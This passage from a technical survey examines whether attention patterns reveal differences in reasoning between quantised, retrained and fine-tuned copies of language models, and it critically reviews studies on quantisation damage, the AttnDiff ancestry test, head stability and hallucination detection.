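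Under this report's definition of divergent reasoning, the 4-bit copy reasons in much the same way as the original, but less precisely. The close match in attention therefore correctly indicates a similar mechanism, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Damage that bypasses the attention pattern

Zhou and colleagues also quantised one type of component at a time and tested the copies on the facts that the model had lost under full 4-bit quantisation. If a copy still answered correctly, errors in that type of component alone were not enough to make the model lose the fact.

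| Stored in 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 89.7% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| Values only | 54.4% | 65.7% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 54.1% |

Llama lost only 10% of these facts when the errors were in the query and key weights, which set the attention pattern directly. It lost 46% when they were in the values and 62% when they were in the MLPs. Mistral's results were similar. In Qwen, quantising the values did about as much harm as quantising the queries and keys. Errors in values and MLPs can still disturb the attention patterns of later layers, but in all four models much of the damage starts in components that don't affect the attention pattern in their own layer.

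This complicates one of the conclusions of *TopoQuant*, which recommended monitoring the query and key weights after finding that quantisation distorted them more than the value weights. The mixed formats in that study store values more precisely than queries and keys, using 6 bits for values in the 5-bit and 4-bit formats, 5 bits in the 3-bit format and 4 bits in the 2-bit format. Rababah and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference. Queries and keys are the right weights to examine for predicting attention, but perhaps not for predicting lost facts.

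### Hesitation in long chains of reasoning

Recalling a capital city takes one step. In a long solution, it also matters where a quantised copy first departs from the original.

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They quantised a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3 bits with AWQ, a method that protects the weights with the most influence on a layer's output. On 500 maths problems, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average response grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

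The 16-bit model made 72 errors. In 19 of them, it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The 3-bit copy made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind, so it could often still do the maths even when its final answer was wrong.

To find where the copies diverged, the researchers gave both the same prefixes and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position. For each token, they then averaged the divergence over the positions where the 3-bit copy had sampled it. "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" were among the tokens with the largest average divergence, while mathematical symbols and formatting had the smallest.

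An intervention supports the idea that these words matter. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 hesitation words, which made the copy less likely to use them. At the best setting, the 3-bit copy's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2% and its responses shortened to 12,900 tokens. Penalising 50 random tokens had little effect.

Lotfi and colleagues compared output probabilities, not attention, but their results suggest comparing attention at hesitation words, where the solution could either continue or turn back. An average over thousands of positions would mostly reflect the routine mathematical steps, on which the copies agree.

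The divergence at a position had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's uncertainty about the next token, so most of the pattern can be predicted without running the quantised copy. If attention also shifts most at uncertain positions, a large shift may only reflect the original model's uncertainty. A useful measure would have to find unusual differences among positions of similar uncertainty.

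### Where attention separates sound copies from broken ones

Between 8 and 5 bits, attention and outputs usually stay close to the original. However, Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that an 8-bit copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 17 points of accuracy in judging film reviews, while the share of neurons that were almost always inactive barely changed. They didn't measure attention, but their result shows that an internal statistic can look normal while performance on a particular task falls sharply.

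At 4 bits, similar attention is good evidence that a copy has not collapsed, but weak evidence about its individual answers. The same can be true at 3 bits. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama with AWQ, using the 2,116 facts that the 4-bit GPTQ copy had lost. The 3-bit AWQ copy got only 18% of them right, yet its attention remained close to the original's. These facts were unusually fragile, so the copy's overall error rate would be much lower. But a screen that relied on average attention would have passed the copy despite its errors on these facts.

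Whether a 3-bit copy counts as broken also depends on the task and the size of the model. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 49% on a broad multiple-choice exam and from 57% to 10% on maths word problems. In the experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, AWQ at 3 bits lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 500 maths problems by 39 points, but QwQ-32B, a model about 20 times as large, lost only 1 point.

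The attention signal is clearest at 2 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, when attention becomes diffuse in heads throughout the network. On the maths word problems, the 2-bit GPTQ copy's attention was already abnormally diffuse at the first generated token. But the failure was just as obvious from the copy's answers, which were correct for only 1% of the problems and often filled with meaningless numbers and repetition.

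Attention can also shift a lot at 2 bits while accuracy falls only slightly. On ARC, the most-attended token in the mixed 2-bit copy of Mistral matched the original's only 66% of the time, yet the copy answered 68.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for the 8-bit copy. Anyone who took 66% agreement as a sign of collapse would have rejected a copy that still worked.

Attention could help detect the individual errors of 3-bit and 4-bit copies that otherwise work. Factual recall would be a good test because errors are common. If 27% of prompts are affected, about 75% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be correct, instead of 14%. Zhou and colleagues' data could show whether attention approaches those rates. Attention would also have to outperform a comparison of next-token probabilities, which directly shows when another token is about to overtake the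 right answer.

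## Copies trained separately or fine-tuned from one model

Quantisation keeps a model's weights close to their original values. Retraining from another seed changes nearly all of them, and fine-tuning can give a copy quite different skills. If attention similarity reflected similarity in ability, two retrainings that predict text equally well should have more similar attention patterns than a general model and a programming model built from it. The published scores show the opposite, although much of that result comes from how researchers calculated them.

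### Retraining the same architecture

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models in 26 configurations to find out how much a head's attention pattern depends on the seed. Twenty-four of the configurations had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. They trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, trained from five seeds each on 9 billion tokens.

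They scored each head by best-match cosine similarity. For head $i$ in model $m$, the stability is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of retrainings, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, and it rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened in deeper models. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40–80% of the way through. Current models have many more layers, so their middle heads may depend on the seed even more, but retraining a large model dozens of times to check would be very expensive.

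Some of the dip could come from heads that do the same job in different layers. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but in different places. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. If heads were compared only within the same layer, a layer 3 head in one seed and its layer 4 counterpart in another would count as a poor match. However, when Bali and colleagues let each head match a head in any layer, the scores rose only slightly and the dip remained, so differences in layer probably explain little of it.

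### What goes into a score of 0.70

A cosine of 0.70 doesn't mean that two heads are 70% alike. Attention sinks alone could produce it. Suppose two heads both give the first token 60% of their attention in every row and put the other 40% on different words. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} = 0.69$$

although they agree on nothing except the sink. At 68%, the average that Papamichalis and Ruane measured in the smallest GPT-2, it would be 0.82. Bali and colleagues compared whole patterns, and their software adds a start token to each prompt by default, so sinks may have raised many of their scores.

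Separately trained copies would share attention sinks even if they had learned nothing else in common. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) trace the sink to the architecture in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. In an untrained transformer, attention is almost even, so a head's output at position $i$ is roughly the average of $i$ unrelated value vectors. If each value has variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/i$. The variance is therefore $\sigma^2$ at the first token and $\sigma^2/16$ at the sixteenth, whatever the random seed. Li and colleagues report that this imbalance is causally linked to the sinks in trained models.

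Choosing the best match for each head also raises the scores, by different amounts in different layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head with a common pattern can have a close match in any retrained copy, even if no head there has the same function. The high scores in the early and late layers may therefore partly reflect how similar the heads within each layer are. One way to check is to find each head's best match among the other heads of its own model, and count only the similarity above that level as agreement between seeds.

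Prompt length has a large effect too. The researchers cut 20 prompts to lengths from 5 to 50 words, and stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. But the score would fall even if the heads didn't change their behaviour at all. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

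$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two heads with entirely different habits look fairly similar on a short prompt because they have few places to attend.

Weight decay clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, and barely changed how well they predicted text. Bali and colleagues had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation in the 8-layer configurations ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. They suggest that limiting weight growth makes training produce more similar heads.

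A less interesting explanation is that weight decay may shrink the queries and keys, which lowers the attention scores and spreads attention more evenly. Suppose two heads each favour a different one of three tokens, with a score of 2 for the favourite and 0 for the others. The cosine between their rows is 0.28. If weight decay halves the scores, the cosine rises to 0.69, even though the heads still favour different tokens. Comparing the attention scores before the softmax, after rescaling them to a common size, would help separate the two explanations. In GPT-2 small, the runs with weight decay also used twice the learning rate, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

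### Whether the unstable heads matter

The unstable heads' dependence on the seed matters for reasoning only if those heads do something useful. Bali and colleagues tested this in one retraining of each configuration by setting the output of one head at a time to zero and measuring the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, they correlated the rise with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but overall they suggest that unstable heads matter more in later layers than in earlier ones. In a layer with 8 heads, each correlation is based on only eight points and would have to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to reach conventional significance. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to dismiss unstable heads, but only weak evidence that they are the most important ones.

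They also found that the retrainings' residual streams were consistently more stable than their attention heads. This would help explain how different heads can lead to similar predictions, since later layers read the sum of the heads' outputs rather than each head separately. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine, and scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable. CKA can also stay high after a representation is substantially damaged, as Ding and colleagues found with BERT.

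Retrained copies also behave differently from one another. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that generated text can reveal which of several models produced it, even when the models were trained on the same data and differ only in their seed. Li and colleagues found a possible source of such quirks. When they fed random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, for up to 10% of the inputs. With another seed, it favoured a different token. In a separate test, weak traces of the initial preferences survived training. Differences in attention between seeds may therefore accompany small differences in behaviour that an average such as perplexity hides. Attention patterns alone can't show whether the copies also have different circuits.

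### AttnDiff, a test of ancestry

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone has altered a published model, for example by fine-tuning it, and released it as their own. It computes a measure from the model's attention in five steps, and the measure is meant to remain reliable after such changes.

1. They wrote 60 pairs of prompts, ten in each of six fields, including mathematics, code, medicine and safety. The two prompts in a pair differ in one word that reverses or changes the meaning. One pair states that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect.
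2. They ran both prompts through the model and subtracted one attention pattern from the other in every head, $\Delta A = \tilde A - A$. If the prompts had different numbers of tokens, they first averaged neighbouring entries to bring the patterns to the same size.
3. They calculated the singular values of each $\Delta A$, which measure the sizes of the independent components that add up to the whole table, and kept the largest three.
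4. They joined these numbers for all the heads. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 3,072 numbers for each pair of prompts. Stacking the 60 pairs gives a table $F$ with 60 rows.
5. They did the same for the second model, giving $F'$, and compared the two tables by CKA.

To calculate CKA, they multiplied each table by its own transpose, giving $K = FF^\top$ and $K' = F'F'^\top$. Each entry of $K$ compares the model's responses to two of the prompt pairs. After centring both tables, written $\bar K$ and $\bar K'$, the score is

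$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar K'\rangle}{\lVert\bar K\rVert\,\lVert\bar K'\rVert}$$

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Both tables are 60 by 60 however many heads the models have, so nobody has to decide which heads to pair.

Zhang and colleagues also computed the score without the subtraction, using the attention patterns from the original prompts. The table shows both scores for several models compared with Llama-2-7B. The first four are its descendants, and the others were trained separately.

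| Model | Further training | AttnDiff | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion tokens | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.989 | 0.513 |
| Llemma-7B (mathematics) | 700 billion | 0.986 | 0.290 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unrelated | 0.230 | 0.475 |
| MPT-7B | Unrelated | 0.219 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated | 0.217 | 0.431 |
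| Yi-6B | Unrelated | 0.036 | 0.254 |

Every descendant scores far above every unrelated model with the subtraction, but without it CodeLlama scores barely higher than Llama-3-8B, and Llemma scores lower than most of the unrelated models. The attention of these two descendants had therefore changed a great deal, and their near-perfect AttnDiff scores show only that one aspect of it had stayed the same.

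### How reliable the scores are

The separation is less clean than the paper's headline figures of over 0.98 for descendants and under 0.22 for unrelated models. Llama-3-8B, an unrelated model, scores slightly above 0.22. In a larger test with 36 descendants and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 caught all the descendants but, to judge from the published precision, wrongly flagged eight unrelated models. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed eight descendants. Those misses are odd because the individual scores Zhang and colleagues list for descendants of Llama-2-7B are all above 0.98.

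Another set of figures is mathematically inconsistent. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, and the angle between two tables can't be larger than the sum of their angles to a third. FuseLLM-7B, which combines the behaviour of several models, scored 0.996 with Llama-2-7B, an angle of 5 degrees, and 0.785 with MPT-7B, an angle of 38 degrees. Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B can then be at most 43 degrees apart, so their score should be at least 0.73, but the reported score is 0.219. Unless the prompts or the procedure changed between the tests, at least one of the three scores must be wrong.

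The main result holds for many kinds of descendant despite these problems, but they make small differences hard to interpret. The same Gemma-2 model and its fine-tuned descendant scored 0.932 in one test and 0.992 in another with different prompts. That gap is larger than the one between WizardMath and CodeLlama.

### Quantised copies and deliberate evasion

Zhang and colleagues also tested six models quantised with GPTQ. Five scored 0.989 or more, including 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The sixth, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.945. But the quantised copies were chat or instruction-tuned, while the references were base models, so each score reflects both quantisation and tuning.

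A score of 0.945 is still easily high enough to recognise ancestry. Zhou and colleagues found that a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B failed to recall 27% of the facts that the original recalled. The two teams used different checkpoints, so the score and the 27% loss don't describe the same copy. Together, the results suggest that a copy could pass the ancestry test while making many new errors.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether training could remove the signal. They trained the descendant of Gemma-2 for 96 steps to keep predicting text while minimizing the change in attention on some of the prompt pairs. When they used 12 of the 60 pairs in this training, the score on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but the score on 60 fresh pairs stayed at 0.991. Using 48 pairs lowered the score on fresh pairs only to 0.988. The training had mostly changed how the model responded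 to the prompts it had seen.

The altered models still predicted text better than before the training, though not as well as a copy given ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, a developer can change attention patterns on chosen prompts without ruining the outputs. The experiment covered one pair of models and a small amount of training. It also didn't test whether a developer can train a copy to change its answers while keeping the original's attention patterns, an evasion that matters more for detecting divergent reasoning.

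### Why ancestry can outlast skill

The most relevant descendants are models that learned to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was made by training Qwen2.5-14B on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The AttnDiff score between it and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.988, while a method that compares hidden states gave 0.75. Two descendants of Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning had AttnDiff scores of 1.000. If a score can stay this high after a model learns a new way of solving problems, a high score is poor evidence that two copies reason alike.

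The calculation partly explains this. Singular values measure how much attention changes, but not which words are involved. If swapping "never" for "always" makes a head move half of its attention in one row from one word to another, the largest singular value is 0.71 and the rest are zero, whichever two words they are. One copy could shift attention to the word that settles the question and another to a comma, and the three numbers would be the same.

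CKA then discards more information. The score would still be 1 if every change in attention were twice as large in one copy as in the other, or if all the heads swapped roles but still produced the same set of numbers for each prompt. Ignoring such swaps makes sense when identifying a descendant whose heads someone has rearranged, but a study of reasoning might need to detect them.

AttnDiff gives each pair of models a single score based on 60 prompts. It can't identify the prompt on which two copies diverge, so it would need a different design to serve as a screen.

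### Comparing 0.70 with 0.99

The two studies' scores can't show whether a new seed changes attention more than training on 500 billion tokens of programming text, because the studies measured different things. Bali and colleagues took the raw patterns of individual heads, found the best match for each and averaged the results. Zhang and colleagues took the sizes of changes between two prompts and compared how they varied over 60 pairs. Unrelated heads can reach 0.7 on the first measure because they share an attention sink, while most of the unrelated models in the table score below 0.25 on the second. The retraining study also used models with at most 124 million parameters, while most of the ancestry tests used models with several billion.

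The low scores for unrelated models also do not isolate the effect of ancestry, because Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in their data, tokenisers and architecture as well as their starting weights. The comparison lacks a control pair with the same architecture and data but different seeds. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests ancestry from weights, includes this control for small networks without attention. In one benchmark, 16 of the 22 unrelated pairs had learned the same task from different seeds.

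*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models by the tokens they predict. Similarity was 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and 0.22 for models with no known relationship. After a correction for vocabulary, the first two figures were 0.35 and 0.33. Shared training data can therefore make two models look as closely related as a shared base model does, at least in their outputs.

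The experiment would be fairly easy to run because the retrained models of Bali and colleagues are public, as are the nine Pythia seeds that Trott used. If AttnDiff gave such retrainings low scores, its signal would depend on the starting weights, and copies of similar ability would look unrelated. If it gave them high scores, the signal would come largely from the data and architecture, and a high score would no longer be good evidence of ancestry. Running the best-match comparison on Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama would fill the other gap. Since CodeLlama's heads have known counterparts in Llama-2-7B, researchers could also compare them by index and see how much the best-match step adds.

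### A measure built to ignore change

AttnDiff tests whether models share ancestry, and Zhang and colleagues did not propose it as a detector of behavioural change. The effects of fine-tuning are noise in such a test, so they chose a design that suppresses them. They kept three singular values because that number separated descendants from unrelated models well while keeping the table compact. They chose CKA over two alternatives because it gave unrelated models lower scores. The subtraction allowed the method to recognise CodeLlama and Llemma as descendants, since they looked unrelated or nearly so without it. Missing new skills is therefore not a fault in a measure designed for this purpose.

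This is a good defence of AttnDiff. Sceptics also can't conclude from the high scores that attention is unaffected by changes in skill, because the same study found large changes in the raw attention patterns of the two most heavily retrained descendants. The study doesn't establish what caused those changes. They could come from new ways of handling a problem, stronger attention sinks, or adaptation to the style of code and mathematical text.

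The scores for separate fields weakly suggest that some of the change is related to skill. WizardMath scored 0.965 on the mathematics prompts and at least 0.986 in the other five fields. A descendant fine-tuned on financial text scored 0.953 on economics and at least 0.997 elsewhere. CodeLlama fits this pattern less well, because it scored 0.963 on code but only 0.906 on the safety prompts. Each score rests on ten pairs of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found that 15 or fewer made even unrelated models look similar, so the true drops may be larger. Testing attention as a sign of divergent reasoning would also require checking whether the models' answers changed on the same prompts, which the researchers didn't do.

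## Which layers and heads carry information about reasoning

Researchers can look for the layers and heads that matter for a model's reasoning by measuring where attention differs between copies, or by altering a layer or head and checking whether the answer changes. The two methods don't always identify the same layers and heads.

### Attention as a sign of wrong answers

How concentrated a model's attention is can help predict whether its answer is right, as van Dijk (2026) found in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. For each head and each token of an answer, van Dijk measured the KL divergence between the head's attention row $p$ and a uniform row $u$, which gives each of the $T$ available positions a weight of $1/T$:

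$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{1/T} = \ln T - H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the row, so the divergence is zero for even attention and largest when all the weight is on one token. Averaging the divergence over the answer gives one number per head. A logistic regression, trained on answers marked right or wrong, combines these numbers into a probability that a new answer is right. A penalty pushes most of its coefficients to zero, so it relies on a limited set of heads.

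The detector's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.89–0.91 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), about 0.84 on trivia, 0.78–0.80 on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 0.77–0.95 on maths word problems.

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the detector scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for another attention-based method, 0.70 for semantic entropy (which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers), and 0.55 for perplexity. With Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.91 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.82 for a probe of hidden states, but it scored slightly lower than the probe on trivia. Van Dijk took the competing scores from other papers, and unlike this detector, some of those methods, including perplexity, don't learn from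 marked answers.

Part of the signal may come from text length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, its divergence is 2.3 when 100 tokens are available and 3.0 when 200 are, even though the head is just as selective. On trivia, answer length alone would give an AUROC of 0.64, because longer answers were wrong more often.

The difference between right and wrong answers was strongest in the middle layers. The middle third of the network held 54% of the heads that the detector selected in Llama and 46% in Mistral, but in Qwen the middle and last thirds each held 36%. When van Dijk removed the middle-layer features from the Llama detector for trivia, its AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.844, while removing the late-layer features raised it to 0.862. Both changes are small compared with the variation between other runs on the same model, dataset and answer tokens, which scored from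 0.835 to 0.871. The test changed only the detector's inputs and not the language model, so it doesn't show that the model's answers depended on the middle layers.

Van Dijk also reports that the signal is concentrated on names, which made up 73% of the 1% of words with the highest divergence. But names made up 67% of all 1,445 words in that analysis, and the top 1% is only about 15 words.

No head, identified by its layer and number, was selected in all three model families, as we should expect of models trained separately. Even within one model, no head was selected on all four datasets, which is more informative. That doesn't prove that each task uses different heads, because the penalty tends to keep one of several similar heads and drop the rest. Removing the 50 most influential heads did not hurt the detector at all.

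This detector works within one model and does not compare copies. It would need to be retrained for each copy. Its divergence, like entropy, does not depend on which words a head attends to.

### Where further training changes attention

In *From Building Blocks to Planning*, Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and compared its attention with the original model's. The training set had 12,000 tasks, each involving one rotation, movement or resizing of a shape drawn in text characters. They averaged the attention scores over all the heads in each layer and measured the KL divergence between the two models. Among the 28 layers, numbered from 0, the divergence was highest at layers 16 and 20 and much lower in the first and last layers. The fine-tuned model also paid more attention to the characters that form the shapes, mainly in the same middle layers.

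The study did not intervene on these layers, and the change in attention came with no gain in planning. On a planning task that combined several transformations, the fine-tuned model earned an average reward of −0.07, compared with 0.07 for the original and a maximum of 2.7. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward to 2.46, but the study analysed attention only before that stage, so it is unknown whether attention changed again as planning improved.

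Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, combined both methods on models that answer questions about images. They studied three published training recipes, each with a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. In all three, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and late layers, and left the early layers largely unchanged.

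To test whether those layers mattered, they first built hybrids from the supervised and reinforced models. A hybrid with supervised early layers and reinforced middle and late layers beat the supervised model by 1 to 5 points in all three recipes, both on text-only maths and a test of whether the model could use an image as well as a written description of it. But a hybrid with reinforced early and middle layers and supervised late layers did about as well, gaining 0 to 4 points on maths and 2 to 8 on the image test, so the reinforced late layers were evidently not essential.

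They then repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Text-only maths | Image and description |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 |
| After, all layers trained | 34 | 29 |
| After, early third frozen | 36 | 31 |
| After, middle third frozen | 38 | 29 |
| After, late third frozen | 34 | 27 |

In Li and colleagues' own results, the model kept the whole gain in maths and six of the eight points on the image test when the late third of its layers was frozen. This contradicts their conclusion that preventing changes in the late layers eliminates the improvements. Freezing the middle third lowered a separate measure of vision from 33 to 25 but did not prevent the gains in reasoning. Attention changed consistently in these layers, yet the model could improve with either third frozen.

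### Heads that emerge in reasoning models

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced the circuit of components that influenced a model's output on contest maths problems, before and after the model was trained to reason at length. They call an individual attention head "emergent" if it belongs to the circuit only after training, whether or not its attention pattern changed.

The depth of these heads depended on the training method and the model. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, added heads mostly in the early and middle layers. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added them in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. It added only a few heads in Qwen, and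 these appeared and disappeared during training, but it added many more in Llama.

Disabling five to ten emergent heads at a time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its score on the 2024 AIME contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Its score on the 2025 contest fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling emergent heads the same way raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

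The controls make even the smaller model's results hard to interpret. Disabling heads from a trivia circuit reduced all of the model's scores to zero, so a collapse after removing a few heads doesn't show that those heads specialise in reasoning. Park and colleagues also used prompts that contrasted typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular", to find the circuits. Some of the emergent heads may therefore contribute to the conversational style of reasoning models and have little to do with how they solve problems.

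### Receiver heads

Some sentences in a long solution, such as a decision to try another method, matter more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked whether particular heads concentrate attention on these sentences, using 20 solutions to ten maths problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out nearby pairs. Heads that concentrate on a few sentences, which the researchers call "receiver heads", produce a distribution with high kurtosis, meaning that a few extreme values dominate it.

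The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. They mostly attended to sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. To measure how much a sentence mattered, the researchers regenerated the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have a larger effect on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

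Bogdan and colleagues also ran the solutions through the Qwen base model, from before reasoning training, as a teacher-forced comparison of two copies. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. The base model's attention may have been more diffuse partly because the text was unfamiliar, since the reasoning model had written all of it. The researchers found no such difference when they repeated the test with a reasoning model distilled into Llama-8B. Receiver heads were also more common in the late layers of the Qwen model, but not in those of the Llama model.

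Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing other heads, but only when many were removed. The intact Qwen model solved 64.1% of a set of maths problems. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. The model solved 48.8% with 256 receiver heads removed and 52.7% with 256 random heads removed from the same layers, a difference well within the margin of error. With 512 removed, the figures were 27.7% and 37.3%. That difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about any particular head because over a quarter of the model's heads were removed.

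### Shuffled reasoning as a control

The attention a sentence receives also depends on its position. As a solution gets longer, each sentence competes with more others for attention, which reduces its share. But a sentence near the end is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, which increases its share. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and correct for them only by leaving out pairs of nearby sentences.

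A shuffled-reasoning control can separate attention to content from attention to position. The researcher puts the sentences of a solution in a random order and runs the model on the original and shuffled versions by teacher forcing. Suppose a head attends strongly to the fifth sentence, "Let me try decimal instead", and the shuffle moves that sentence to twelfth place. The head is responding to content if it still attends strongly to that sentence, and to position if it attends strongly to whichever sentence is now fifth. The researcher needs to average the results over many orders, because a sentence that lands near the end has few later tokens that could attend to it.

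For two copies, the control requires running both models on both the original and the shuffled text. If the copies still differ at the same positions after shuffling, the difference is probably caused by position. If the difference follows particular sentences, their content is the more likely cause. If the difference disappears, it depended on the order of the steps, as we would expect of attention involved in following an argument.

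The control also needs a check on answers, since a model may attend to its written steps without relying on them. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) shuffled reasoning steps in this way but measured answers, not attention. On maths word problems, shuffling changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 84% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.4 and 2.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model's answer barely depends on the order of its steps, two copies could attend to those steps quite differently without any effect on their answers. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unnatural and may simply confuse the model.

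### Thinking leakage

The experiments in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come closest to tying attention causally to a change in reasoning between copies. They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the software adds an empty reasoning block to the end of the prompt, so the reasoning appears to be finished already. The block has four tokens: an opening marker, a blank line, a closing marker and another blank line.

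The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by GRPO on maths problems, always in non-thinking mode. The largest model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode. Training might have taught the model new methods or reactivated the thinking mode that the empty block normally suppresses.

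To tell these apart, they fed fixed responses to the models, so that the text was the same in every comparison. They averaged the original model's internal state over each response in both modes and called the difference $v$. If training or an intervention changes the average state in non-thinking mode by $\delta$, the movement towards thinking mode is

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \delta, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

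where the top line is a dot product. A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means movement as large as the full difference between the modes. After training, $\alpha$ at the middle layer was 0.56, 0.40 and 0.21 for the 8-, 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. In the largest, the state had moved about as far in other directions too, so the thinking mode doesn't account for the whole change.

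The next step was to find out how the empty block has its effect. The two prompts differ only in those four tokens, so information about the mode can reach the response only through attention to them. About 90% of heads in the original models gave the block less than 1% of their attention, while five to seven heads per model gave it at least 10%. Zhu and colleagues then set the attention from the response to the block to zero in selected heads of the original model and rescaled the remaining attention weights. The table shows the resulting values of $\alpha$.

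| Heads with attention to the block removed | 8 billion | 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

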